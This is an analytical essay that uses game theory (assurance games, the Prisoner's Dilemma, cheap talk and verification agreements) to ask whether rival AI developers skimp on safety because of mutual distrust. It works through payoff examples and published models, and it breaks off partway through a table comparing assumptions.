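# Verification Agreements and Mutual Distrust Among Competing Developers

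## What is a deadlock held in place by beliefs?

Two rivals can end up in an outcome that neither wants because each expects the other to behave badly and guards against it. Jean-Jacques Rousseau described a case in the eighteenth century. A party of hunters can catch a deer only if every man stays at his post, and then a hare runs past. Each hunter prefers a share of the deer to a hare, so he will stay if he thinks the others will. But if he suspects that one of them will chase the hare, he does better to chase it himself. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applies the story to states that would all prefer to disarm together but arm anyway, because being the only disarmed state is the worst position.

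Companies that build advanced AI may face a similar deadlock. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), introduces its model of a technology race with this exchange.

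One proposed way out is for the rivals to promise better conduct and let each other check it. Whether that can work between parties who distrust each other depends a good deal on the kind of deadlock they are in. A small numerical example shows how the kinds differ.

### Two developers

Suppose two AI developers can each invest, which means paying the full cost of safety work, or skimp, which means cutting that work to move faster. They choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. The table gives one developer's payoff, and the other developer's table is identical. The units are invented, and only the order of the numbers and the gaps between them matter.

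| This developer's choice | Rival invests | Rival skimps |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 10 | 0 |
| Skimp | 7 | 4 |

If both developers invest in safety, both get their best result. A developer that skimps while its rival invests gets ahead, but its product is less safe, so its payoff is 7. If both skimp, neither gains a lead and both bear the risk. A developer that invests alone does worst, because it pays for the safety work, falls behind, and the rival's unsafe system is still in use.

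An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. This game has two. When both developers invest, one that switches to skimping drops from 10 to 7. When both skimp, one that switches to investing drops from 4 to 0. The outcomes in which one invests and the other skimps are unstable, since either developer would gain by copying the other.

A game like this, in which each player prefers to cooperate if and only if the other does, is called an assurance game or stag hunt. The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, traces the name "assurance game" to a 1967 article by Amartya Sen. In the simplest version, hunting hare is the safe choice and pays the same whatever the other hunter does. Skyrms also counts games like the one above as stag hunts, though in them the safe choice pays somewhat more when the other player takes the risky one.

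The deadlock is the bad equilibrium. Both developers know they would be better off at 10 than at 4, but neither can reach 10 by acting alone. Their beliefs keep them at 4, not their preferences. Each skimps because it expects the other to skimp, and both expectations turn out to be correct.

### How much trust the good outcome needs

Let *p* be the probability that a developer assigns to its rival's investing. If it invests, it expects 10*p*, because it gets nothing when the rival skimps. If it skimps, it expects 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Investing is worthwhile when

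10*p* ≥ 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*),

which simplifies to 7*p* ≥ 4, or *p* ≥ 4/7. This threshold, about 57 per cent, is the required trust, written *p*\*. A developer that thinks its rival 60 per cent likely to invest should invest. At 50 per cent it should skimp, although it would much prefer the outcome in which both invest.

The 4/7 can be derived more quickly from two differences in payoff. A developer that invests gets 4 less than it would by skimping if its rival skimps (0 instead of 4), and 3 more if its rival invests (10 instead of 7). The required trust is the possible loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, or 4/(4 + 3).

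So the threshold depends on the payoffs, and the loss from being let down has a large effect on it. Jervis thought the fear of exploitation was the strongest force behind the security dilemma, in which one state's attempts to make itself safer leave others less safe. In his example, a hunter who will starve unless he eats today may chase the rabbit even if he trusts his companions. In the running example, raising the lone investor's payoff from 0 to 2 lowers required trust from 4/7 to 2/5. If investing alone would ruin the company, with a payoff of, for example, −20, required trust rises to 8/9. Two developers with the same opinion of their rivals can therefore choose differently if only one of them could survive being let down.

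Skyrms, following David Hume, points out that when everyone must cooperate, adding people multiplies the problem of trust. Suppose there are five developers, and the "rival invests" column applies only if all four of the others invest. If their choices are independent, each of the four must be about 87 per cent likely to invest before the fifth should join them.

### Which equilibrium should they expect?

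In their 1988 book, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two ways of ranking equilibria. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player at least as much and some player more. Mutual investing payoff-dominates mutual skimping because each developer gets 10 instead of 4. Risk dominance compares how much each player would lose by being the only one to leave each equilibrium. A developer loses 3 by leaving mutual investing and 4 by leaving mutual skimping. Multiplying the two players' losses gives 3 × 3 = 9 for investing and 4 × 4 = 16 for skimping. Mutual skimping is risk-dominant because its product is larger.

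In a symmetric game like this one, treating the rival's choice as a coin toss gives the same answer. A developer with no idea what its rival will do sets *p* at one half, and so expects 5 from investing and 5.5 from skimping. Skimping is risk-dominant whenever required trust is above one half.

The two criteria disagree, and it is not obvious which one to follow. The case for payoff dominance, which draws on an idea of Thomas Schelling's, is that the players know they would persuade each other to choose the better outcome if they could talk, so they can reach it without talking. In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, the economists van Damme and Carlsson (1993) reply that this comes close to assuming that the players reason as a group, when the difficulty is that each has to decide alone. They give the example of a bet in which you win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and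 lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. You both gain if you both accept, but you should want to be 90 per cent sure that the stranger will accept before you do. They suspect that many people would hesitate even after talking to the stranger.

Harsanyi and Selten put payoff dominance first, though according to van Damme and Carlsson the pair knew that the justification was questionable, and Harsanyi changed his mind in 1995. Carlsson and van Damme had earlier found that a little uncertainty about the payoffs is enough to justify choosing by risk dominance in two-player games. So pointing out how much better off everyone would be at 10 is not enough to get developers there, though this doesn't prove that real developers with these payoffs would skimp. In this example they are close, since a developer's confidence needs to rise only from 50 per cent to 57.

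### When beliefs are not the problem

Now suppose the other payoffs stay the same, but skimping while the rival invests yields 12 instead of 7, perhaps because the developer that gets ahead takes most of the market.

| This developer's choice | Rival invests | Rival skimps |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 10 | 0 |
| Skimp | 12 | 4 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. A developer that skimps gets 12 instead of 10 if the other invests, and 4 instead of 0 if the other skimps. Mutual skimping is now the only equilibrium, although both developers would still prefer 10 each to 4 each.

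Here a developer does better by skimping, whatever it believes about its rival. The condition for investing becomes 10*p* ≥ 12*p* + 4(1 − *p*), which requires *p* to be at least 2, and no probability exceeds 1. The advantage of skimping is 4 − 2*p*, which only narrows from 4 to 2 as *p* rises from 0 to 1, so a developer that fully trusted its rival would still skimp.

From outside, the two games can look the same, with two companies cutting corners and each blaming the other. The difference is whether a company would still skimp if it were certain that its rival was investing. In the assurance game the answer is no, because investing yields 10 and skimping only 7, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma it is yes, because skimping yields 12 and investing only 10. The interviewer asked Hassabis roughly this question, and both his answer and Amodei's are what a player in an assurance game would say.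 But an executive in a Prisoner's Dilemma would have good reason to say the same in public.

A small change in payoffs can turn one game into the other. If the reward for skimping against an investor rises from 7 to 9, the required trust is 4/5. At 10 it is 1, and above 10 no amount of trust is enough. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a similar switch in a model where unsafe developers risk losing everything. If two developers must each commit to always being safe or always being unsafe, mutual unsafety is the only equilibrium while the maximum risk is below about 0.515. Between 0.515 and 0.921, mutual safety is also an equilibrium, and above 0.921 it is the only one.

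Repetition can also turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt. In Skyrms's example, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. After each round there is a 60 per cent chance of another. Skyrms allows two strategies: always defect, or cooperate until the other player defects and then defect for good. Over the whole series, two conditional cooperators expect 7.5 each, while a constant defector who meets one expects only 7. Two constant defectors expect 5 each, and a conditional cooperator who meets a constant defector expects 4. Players therefore no longer gain by defecting against a conditional cooperator, but they do better to defect against a constant defector, so cooperation still depends on trust. The repeated game is a stag hunt with required trust of two thirds.

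Conditional cooperation also depends on each player being able to tell what the other did. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, the political scientist Kenneth Oye (1985) lists the ability to distinguish cooperation from defection among the factors that affect whether rivals cooperate. Developers who cannot see each other's safety work lack this ability unless they arrange a way to check.

### What a developer might be wrong about

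So far, "trust" has meant a belief about whether the rival will invest. That belief usually depends on other beliefs, each of which can fail independently.

One such belief is about the rival's type, meaning its private preferences. The rival may have the payoffs of the first table and be willing to invest if it expects the other developer to invest, or it may have those of the second and skimp regardless. Harsanyi made it possible to analyse such doubts formally. The scientific background to the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics credits him with extending the idea of equilibrium to games whose players do not know each other's preferences. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) use this approach in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* to study conflict between states, with "normal" types who would cooperate if others did and "bad" types who never cooperate. They derive the highest level of mistrust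 at which normal types can still cooperate. With the payoffs of the first table, that level is 3/7. A developer can therefore believe there is up to about a 43 per cent chance that its rival is the type that never invests, and still invest, provided it expects a willing rival to do so.

Even if each developer is certain that the other is willing, mutual skimping remains an equilibrium, because a willing developer that expects its rival to skimp will skimp too. Intentions can also change. Jervis notes that decision makers cannot bind their successors, and a company can change its chief executive as easily as a state can change its government.

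The remaining kind is the higher-order belief, a belief about what the rival believes, including what it believes about oneself. Suppose developers A and B are both willing to invest. Everyone knows this about A, but A thinks there is an even chance that B never would, and B knows that A thinks so. A's mistrust is above the 3/7 threshold, so A skimps. B can predict this, so B skimps too. More information about A's preferences would not help, because B already knows that A is willing. A has to change its mind about B, and B then has to learn that A has done so.

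Real disputes combine these. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use "misunderstanding" only for uncertainty about what the other side has perceived or how trusting it is. They give the example of Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as Speaker of the US House of Representatives, which most Americans saw as consistent with the status quo and China saw as a significant escalation. A government in this position can understand its own conduct and still be wrong about how the other side has interpreted it.

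### Agreeing to be checked

In a verification agreement, the parties accept checks on promised conduct and may themselves respond to what the checks find. The checks could be visits by inspectors, access to records, or an outside assessor working inside the company. A developer that finds its rival skimping can stop investing or leave the agreement.

Enforcement by an outside authority, by contrast, changes the payoffs directly. If a regulator can fine any skimping developer 5 units, skimping in the first table yields 2 against an investor and −1 against a skimper. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it yields 7 and −1. Investing is better in every case, so neither developer needs to predict what the other will do, though both need to believe the regulator will enforce the fine. States have no such authority above them, as Jervis stresses, and rival developers in different countries may not have one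 either.

How much a lack of enforcement matters depends on the game. In a stag hunt, as van Damme and Carlsson observe, players do not need a binding agreement to reach the efficient outcome, because nobody gains by abandoning it unilaterally. They only need enough confidence that the others will cooperate. In a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, such confidence does not help, because each player gains by defecting even if the other cooperates, and an inspector who could not impose a penalty would only record the breach. Amodei's worry about enforceability is therefore more serious if developers are in a Prisoner's Dilemma than if they are in a stag hunt.

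Developers in an assurance game lack confidence in each other, so checking looks like the right kind of remedy. A developer that can discover a rival's skimping in time to respond has less to lose by investing in safety, and so needs less trust to begin. But it must still sign, open itself to inspection, and pay for safety work before it sees the first report on its rival, relying on what it already believes. Skyrms says that hare hunters will become stag hunters only if each changes her beliefs about what the other will do, and that game theory based on rational choice doesn't explain how such a change happens. A verification agreement might bring about that change, or it might be something that only developers who already trust each other would sign.

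## Why does distrust last, and can talk end it?

Distrust lasts in the bad equilibrium because it is accurate, so experience doesn't correct it as it usually would a mistaken belief. A developer that looked back over ten years of its rival's conduct would find skimping throughout and have no reason to change its mind.

A developer can still be mistaken about how its rival would respond to a move that neither makes. Suppose the two choose again every year and can see what the other did the year before. Both are skimping, and Developer A considers investing this year in the hope that B will follow next year. A would get 0 this year instead of 4. If B did follow, A would get 10 next year, for a two-year total of 10 instead of 8, and after that it would get 6 more a year than by skimping. But A believes that B would go on skimping and collect its 7 a year. B believes the same about A, so neither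 ever tries, though both may be wrong.

This is a self-confirming equilibrium, a term from Levine and Fudenberg (1993), *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. Each player does the best it can given its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play, but they may be false about what would follow a move that no player makes. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call such false beliefs "superstitions". A is right to skimp if B would exploit a rival that invests, but A is giving up 6 a year for nothing if B would invest too. A sees B skimp every year in either case, so it can't learn from the record which is true.

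### How a few uncooperative developers spread distrust

Two willing developers can also distrust each other with no history. Suppose that required trust varies evenly from 0.6 to 1.05 across developers, and that each developer knows only its own. Those whose required trust is above 1, about 11 per cent (0.05/0.45), never invest, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The rest would invest if they were sure that their rival would.

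The rival may be one of the 11 per cent, so no one's confidence can exceed 0.889. Developers whose required trust lies between 0.889 and 1 therefore skimp as well. Everyone can work this out, which lowers confidence again.

| Confidence that the rival will invest | Share of developers willing to invest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.889 |
| 0.889 | 0.642 |
| 0.642 | 0.093 |
| 0.093 | 0 |

Each share is the confidence minus 0.6, divided by 0.45. In the last row the confidence is below 0.6, the lowest trust any developer requires, so nobody invests. Investment collapses through the developers' reasoning alone, before either has acted, even though in about 79 per cent of pairs both would have preferred to invest together.

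The example is a special case of the model in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, by the economists Baliga and Sjöström (2004). Two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, each gets 0. A government that holds back while the other builds loses *d*. Building costs *c* and gains *µ* if the other government holds back. Each government knows its own cost but not the other's, and the two costs are drawn independently from the same distribution, whose highest value is below *d*. Setting *d* = 10, *µ* = 3 and *c* = 6, and adding 10 to every payoff, gives the two developers' payoff table. Required trust is (*d* − *c*)/(*d* − *µ*). This exceeds 1 when a government's cost is below *µ*, so that government builds no matter what it expects the other to do.

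Whether distrust spreads to everyone depends on how costs vary. Let *F*(*c*) be the share of governments with a cost of *c* or less. Baliga and Sjöström's "multiplier condition" holds if *F*(*c*) × *d* is at least *c* for every possible cost. They prove that universal building is then the only equilibrium for any *µ* above zero. The condition implies that at any level of confidence, the share of governments willing to hold back is smaller than that confidence, as in every row of the table above. An even spread of costs always meets the condition, so far less than 11 per cent is enough to cause the collapse. If required trust runs evenly from about 0.576 to 1.009, only 2 per cent never invest, but the share willing to invest still falls from 0.98 to 0.93, 0.83, 0.58, 0.01 and then zero.

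The condition fails if governments with low costs are rare enough. If the other 89 per cent of developers all had a required trust of 4/7, a confidence of 0.889 would be enough for all of them, and the distrust would spread no further. How far distrust spreads therefore depends on the share of uncooperative players, how many others are nearly uncooperative, and how many more would stop cooperating if those did.

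Baliga and Sjöström trace the argument to Thomas Schelling's work of 1960. Jervis had attributed the arms spiral partly to actors who do not understand it, but in this model it happens even though everyone understands it perfectly. The spiral requires doubt on both sides. If everyone in the first example knew that B's required trust was 0.7, any A outside the 11 per cent could invest, expecting B to do the same. B's confidence would then be 0.889, which is more than it needs.

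### Doubt about a fact that both sides share

In that model, each side's cost affects only its own payoff. Rivals may also be unsure of something that affects them both, such as how much a new technology favors whoever cuts corners. Economists study this with "global games", in which each player observes the true payoffs with a small error. Carlsson and van Damme's case for risk dominance comes from their work on these games.

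Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, apply the approach to two countries that are unsure whether they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma or a stag hunt. For the developers, this would mean not knowing whether the reward for skimping against an investor is 7, which makes the game a stag hunt, or more than 10, which makes it a Prisoner's Dilemma. Which game they are in depends on a single number, and it is a stag hunt if that number is above zero. In one version, A knows the number exactly, while B's reading may be off by up to a small margin in either direction. Each then thinks the other's reading is equally likely to be above or below its own.

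A developer whose reading is low enough is certain that it is in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so it skimps. One with a slightly higher reading thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that its rival has a lower reading and will therefore skimp. Given the payoffs in the table, it needs to be 57 per cent confident that its rival will cooperate, so it skimps too. The same reasoning applies to each higher reading in turn. Acharya and Ramsay prove that nobody cooperates in the resulting equilibrium, however high the readings are and however small the margin of error.

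A developer whose reading is more than twice the margin above zero is certain that the game is a stag hunt and that its rival is certain of this. But to invest, it must also be confident enough about what the rival believes about the developer's beliefs, and so on indefinitely. When the required trust is 4/7, each further layer of belief raises the reading the developer needs by a seventh of the margin, so no reading is high enough for all the layers. If the required trust were below one half, each further layer would lower the reading needed, and cooperation would be possible.

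The electronic mail game, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1989, has a similar structure of beliefs. Acharya and Ramsay construct a close variant in which the state is a whole number and each country observes either the true number or one more. A country that observes 5 has to consider that its rival may have observed 4. A rival that observed 4 would have to consider that the first country may have observed 3, and so on down to the numbers at which defecting is always better.

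Real executives are unlikely to reason through dozens of such layers, and Acharya and Ramsay treat the layers only as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions about how their counterparts see them. In the even-spread example, willingness falls from 89 per cent to zero in three steps, so the people in it need to do less reasoning.

### Would a skimper make the same promise?

Two willing developers could simply tell each other that they will invest. Economists call this cheap talk, meaning statements that require no sacrifice and bind nobody. Baliga and Sjöström point out that a treaty is also cheap talk if no authority can enforce it.

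The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that such talk should make no difference in a game like this one. In the payoff table, a developer that plans to invest gets 10 instead of 0 if its rival invests, and a developer that plans to skimp gets 7 instead of 4. Both want the rival to invest, so both would promise to invest, and the rival learns nothing from the promise. A rival that was 50 per cent confident that the developer would invest should remain so, and therefore skimp.

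The objection depends on a skimper's payoff being 7 or 4 according to what its rival does. If the skimper got 4 either way, it would have nothing to gain by lying. This is the case in the simplest stag hunt, where a hare hunter gets the same payoff whatever the other hunter does.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, distinguish two properties of a promise. It is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "I will invest" is self-committing because, if the rival believes it and so invests, the developer gets 10 by investing and 7 by skimping. But it is not self-signalling, and in a Prisoner's Dilemma it has neither property. According to Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, Farrell held that listeners should believe a self-committing statement,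 while Aumann thought that only a statement with both properties could guarantee coordination.

Joseph Farrell's reply to Aumann depends on when a developer decides what to do. If it decides to skimp before it speaks, Aumann is right. If it speaks first and decides afterwards, it does best to keep its promise unless it doubts that its rival believed it. On this view, whether an exchange of promises succeeds can depend on whether the players expect it to, and the payoffs don't settle the outcome. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the force of Aumann's argument but still suspect that talk would do a good deal to get the hunters to hunt the stag together. They also note that antitrust law discourages competitors from talking about prices. Aumann's objection also applies to a firm's offer to cut output if its rival does the same, yet such offers are not presumed harmless under the law.

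Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested the disagreement on students in Barcelona. They played stag hunts in which the safe choice paid more if the other player took the risky one, so a player who planned to play safe had a reason to lie about it. One player in each pair sent a written message stating what he or she intended to do. When senders wrote the message before choosing, both players cooperated in 86 per cent of pairings, compared with 16 per cent when there were no messages. The result hardly changed between games with a required trust of 2/3, 5/6 and 7/8. When senders chose before writing the message, the figure was 38 per cent. Nearly everyone cooperated in two of the six groups in that condition, while cooperation soon collapsed in two others. On the most cautious statistical test, results in this condition did not differ significantly from those without messages.

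Charness also ran a Prisoner's Dilemma. Senders promised to cooperate 79 per cent of the time, but they kept only about one such promise in ten, and almost nobody believed them. The students were willing to lie when they gained from it, so reluctance to lie does not fully explain why messages worked in the stag hunt.

Results were less encouraging in Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, where both players sent messages. Charness reports that players in a game of Aumann's type announced the cooperative choice 81 per cent of the time but made it only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent without messages. In a game where the safe choice paid the same whatever the other player did, 77 per cent of choices were cooperative. When Charness reran the Aumann-type game with one-way messages, both players cooperated in 84 per cent of pairings. He offers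 several possible reasons for the difference, including the second message and the pool of students, but doesn't claim to know which is right.

These results count against the strong form of Aumann's claim, that promises in such a game carry no information. But the students were anonymous to one another and had no history of letting each other down. Rivals with such a history might pay less attention to messages, or even ignore them all, in which case neither would have a reason to choose its words carefully. Farrell and Rabin call this a "babbling" equilibrium, and one always exists. They think it absurd when two people share a language and have no reason to lie, but distrustful rivals have such a reason.

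### How talk can work between strangers who might lie

Baliga and Sjöström respond to Aumann's difficulty with an equilibrium in which messages are informative even though every government would like the other to disarm. Governments of intermediate toughness speak aggressively, while the mildest and the toughest both sound conciliatory. It would not be an equilibrium for tougher governments to make threats and milder ones to make promises, because a threat leads the other side to arm, so the toughest governments would rather promise peace.

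In the version of the example in which 2 per cent never invest, solving Baliga and Sjöström's equations sorts developers as follows.

| Required trust | Share of developers | What they say | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.89 | 72% | "I will invest" | Invest if the rival says the same |
| About 0.89 to 0.98 | 21% | "I will skimp" | Invest only if the rival says the same |
| Above about 0.98 | 7% | "I will invest" | Skimp |

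When the two messages differ, both developers skimp. The 21 per cent in the middle would invest only if they were nearly certain that their rival would too. They get that certainty by threatening, because they then invest only with others like themselves and skimp with everyone else, so they never invest while their rival skimps. The main aim of the 7 per cent who lie is to get their rival to invest, and a promise achieves this more often than a threat. The other 72 per cent promise sincerely, because if they threatened, both developers would skimp more often.

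Once the middle group has identified itself, a developer that hears a promise knows it comes from either the 72 per cent or the 7 per cent. It can therefore be about 91 per cent confident that the sender is one of the 72 per cent, and no sincere developer needs more than 89 per cent confidence to invest. The chain of reasoning that had destroyed cooperation breaks because the developers who formed its middle links are no longer in the group. Two developers who meet at random both invest about 57 per cent of the time, whereas without talk they never would. Baliga and Sjöström prove that as *µ* and the share of never-investers approach zero, the probability that everyone cooperates can be made arbitrarily close to 1.

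Never-investors must be very rare for this to work. In the original example, where they are 11 per cent, the equations have no solution. If costs otherwise stay the same, the solution disappears once they exceed about 3 per cent. Even when there is a solution, there are other equilibria, including babbling and one of the same general kind in which peace prevails only about half the time. The theorem therefore establishes that talk can rescue cooperation between rational strangers, but it doesn't predict that this will happen.

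Baliga and Sjöström give a historical example of each of the three ways of talking. Their insincere dove is Hitler. His government signed a naval accord in 1935 that limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one, but he did not intend to respect it. Their hawk is Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. Their sincere dove is Britain in 1912, which proposed a "naval holiday" to Germany and received a hawkish reply. These cases illustrate the theory more than they test it, because Baliga and Sjöström classified the governments already knowing the outcomes.

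### Where talk fails

Acharya and Ramsay add cheap talk to their own games and get much worse results. If only one country can speak, with any finite number of messages, neither ever cooperates, and this result covers the table's payoffs. If both can speak and each has two messages, their proof that cooperation has zero probability applies only when investing alongside an investor is barely better than skimping. With the table's other payoffs, that advantage would have to be less than 4/7, but in the table it is 3. They leave open whether richer two-way talk would help.

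Acharya and Ramsay's relative of the electronic mail game offers the easiest way to see why talk can fail to end distrust. Among the countries that would cooperate after hearing a suitable message, the one with the lowest number has to worry about a rival whose number is one lower, which will defect. That rival also gains if the other side cooperates, so it sends whatever message brings cooperation about, and the message therefore fails to rule it out. This is Aumann's objection again, applied to the player on the borderline. In one of Acharya and Ramsay's examples, where a defector does slightly worse against a cooperator (7) than against another defector (8), one-sided talk does make cooperation possible, but they consider such payoffs less plausible between states.

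Baliga and Sjöström reach a more hopeful result about talk because the governments in their model want different things. Some mainly want to match the other side, while others mainly want the other side to disarm, so they choose different messages. Acharya and Ramsay find no such difference when both sides are judging the same uncertain fact.

Talk is therefore most likely to work when two developers are each fairly sure that the other is willing to cooperate and doubt only whether it will do so this time. Such developers resemble Charness's students, who managed to cooperate even though each had to be at least 7/8 sure of the other for cooperation to be worthwhile. Talk is useless in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where even full trust does not help. The case where both developers are unsure whether they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma or a game where trust is enough is harder than it looks, because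 a developer's sincere assurance about its own intentions does not settle what the other thinks the technology rewards.

Doubt about a rival's type falls in between. Baliga and Sjöström show that talk can make it safe enough to cooperate when committed skimpers are rare, but it cannot expose them. In any equilibrium where talk keeps an arms race from being certain, the most aggressive governments must sometimes arm against a peaceful opponent, since revealing their aggression would only put the other side on guard. In the example, a sincere developer accepts about a 7 per cent chance of meeting a liar and ending up with the worst payoff. If more than a few per cent of developers never invested, the others would need a way to identify liars that did not depend on what developers said.

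Talk can also do little to change a developer's untested belief about how its rival would respond. B can tell A that it would follow if A invested first, but B would say this whether it meant to follow or to take the 7 and keep skimping. If B's word is not enough, A can learn what B intends only by investing, and only if it can then see what B does.

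## Are competing AI developers in such a deadlock?

Distrust keeps AI developers from investing in safety only if they would invest once they were sure their rivals were doing so. Researchers disagree about whether developers would, largely because they make different assumptions about how much a lead is worth, how much an unsafe system harms the developers themselves, and how much safety work costs.

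Those three quantities can produce the running example's payoffs. Suppose each developer starts with 11 units and spends 1 on safety work unless it skimps. If only one developer skimps, it gains a lead worth 3 and its rival loses 3. If one or both skimp, an unsafe system is deployed and each developer loses 7.

| What happens | Calculation | This developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both invest | 11 − 1 | 10 |
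| Only this developer skimps | 11 + 3 − 7 | 7 |
| Both skimp | 11 − 7 | 4 |
| Only this developer invests | 11 − 1 − 3 − 7 | 0 |

Against a rival that invests, skimping gains 4 (the lead plus the saved cost) but brings on a harm of 7 that would otherwise not have happened. Against a rival that skimps, it also gains 4, and the harm happens anyway. Required trust is therefore

*p*\* = (value of the lead + cost of safety) / harm = (3 + 1)/7.

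When the lead and the cost of safety together exceed the harm, *p*\* is above 1 and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The argument about AI developers is mostly about whether this condition holds for them.

### The case for an assurance game

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider whether the United States and China should race to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They borrow two premises, without defending them, from people who want the United States to race: that the first state to build such a system gets a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. They argue that anyone who accepts these premises should conclude that a race is too dangerous to want.

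One danger of racing to build superintelligence is war. If a rival's superintelligence could defeat a country's nuclear deterrent, that country would have a reason to attack the rival's data centres and chip factories before the work was finished. A racing state could avoid an attack if its rivals did not grasp what was at stake, but then it would have no reason to race them. It could try to hide the project, but that would be hard at the necessary scale. Its rivals might also hold off because they expected to win, but that implies a race so close that nobody has time for safety.

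Another danger is losing control of the system. Software that could overpower any army would also threaten the state that built it. The system's capabilities would probably have to grow extremely fast to give one state a decisive lead over rivals with advanced AI of their own, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that their country had over its rivals.

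A state that was sure its rival would hold back would therefore prefer to hold back too. Katzke and Futerman call this a "trust dilemma", also known as an assurance game. In their payoff table, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. The published table gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to one that races alone, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did. But they write that a state should race if its rival does, so the 2 and the 0 are probably the wrong way round. With those numbers swapped, the required trust is 1/9, meaning that a state should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing so is above about 11 per cent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that checks on a treaty could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

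An example elsewhere in the paper implies a much higher figure. In it, the United States believes that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It also believes that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers equally disastrous. It therefore builds, even though it is 80 per cent confident that China would hold back. It would have to be more than 90 per cent confident to hold back itself.

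The example leaves out war and the concentration of power. If these raised the chance of disaster from building to 40 per cent, required trust would fall to 60 per cent, still far above 11 per cent. The two figures differ because the table and the example assign different outcomes to a state that holds back while its rival races. In the table it gets 0 instead of 1, while in the example it ends up at its rival's mercy, which Katzke and Futerman count as a worst-case outcome, on a par with human extinction. They say required trust falls as the gap between the two equilibria widens, but it also depends on how much a state loses by holding back while its rival races, and a decisive military advantage for the rival makes that loss enormous. Their premises give good reason to think the game is an assurance game, but much less reason to think it needs little trust.

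They also suggest that two rational states could trust each other once each recognised that the other was rational. But even then, mutual racing would remain an equilibrium.

### The case for a Prisoner's Dilemma

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models AI competition between economies as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each economy's payoff is its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is a positive number that measures rivalry. Safety work slows the growth of capability. The paper applies the same reasoning to AI laboratories and predicts that both economies and laboratories will cut safety to the lowest viable level.

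Suppose a developer reaches a capability of 10 by skimping and 8 by investing. Skimping then raises its payoff by 2 whatever its rival does. This is true for every value of ψ, since ψ multiplies only the rival's capability, which the developer doesn't control. Skimping is always better because the payoff formula includes only capability.

The same feature means that the formula doesn't always give a Prisoner's Dilemma. If ψ is 0.5, each developer gets 5 when both skimp and 4 when both invest, so both are better off racing. The race makes them both worse off only when ψ is above 1, meaning that a developer minds a gain in its rival's capability more than it values an equal gain in its own. Catalini and colleagues think racing is harmful, but they leave the harm out of the competitors' payoffs because strategic defeat is an immediate risk, while misaligned AI is a future one.

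That may be a fair description of how governments and companies make decisions, but the result depends on it. Suppose ψ is 1 and both developers suffer a harm of 7 if either skimps. Two investors now get 0 each, while a developer that skimps against an investor gets 2 − 7 = −5. This makes it an assurance game with a required trust of 2/7.

Each paper's result thus follows largely from what it assumes the competitors want. The states in *The Manhattan Trap* want to survive, so a lead over a rival that is holding back is worth little to them. The competitors in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* disregard the shared danger and want to be ahead. Real developers probably care about both survival and being ahead. *The Manhattan Trap* quotes Dario Amodei's call for a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority", which suggests that at least one leading developer sees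 value in a lead as well as danger in falling behind.

People who think the prize is decisive can make a case for racing without ignoring the harm. Katzke and Futerman quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". In the running example, raising the value of the lead from 3 to 7 is enough to turn the game into a Prisoner's Dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* replies, in effect, that the prize and the harm grow together, because both come from the system's power. If both double, to 6 and 14, required trust is 7/14, slightly lower than before. This is a good answer to an argument based only on the size of the prize, but the relevant harm is an expected harm, so it also depends on how likely a disaster is. Katzke and Futerman take no position on that likelihood, and argue only that a system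 powerful enough to be decisive would be harder to control than a weaker one. Someone who accepts this and puts the risk at 1 per cent could still reasonably think that the lead is worth more than the expected harm.

### Who suffers the harm, and how it adds up

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest of the example as it was.

| Assumption | Payoff if both invest | Payoff for skimping against an investor | Game |
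|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 7 | Assurance game |
| The lead is worth 7 instead of 3 | 10 | 11 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Safety work costs 5 instead of 1 | 6 | 7 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Each developer bears half the harm, 3.5 instead of 7 | 10 | 10.5 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
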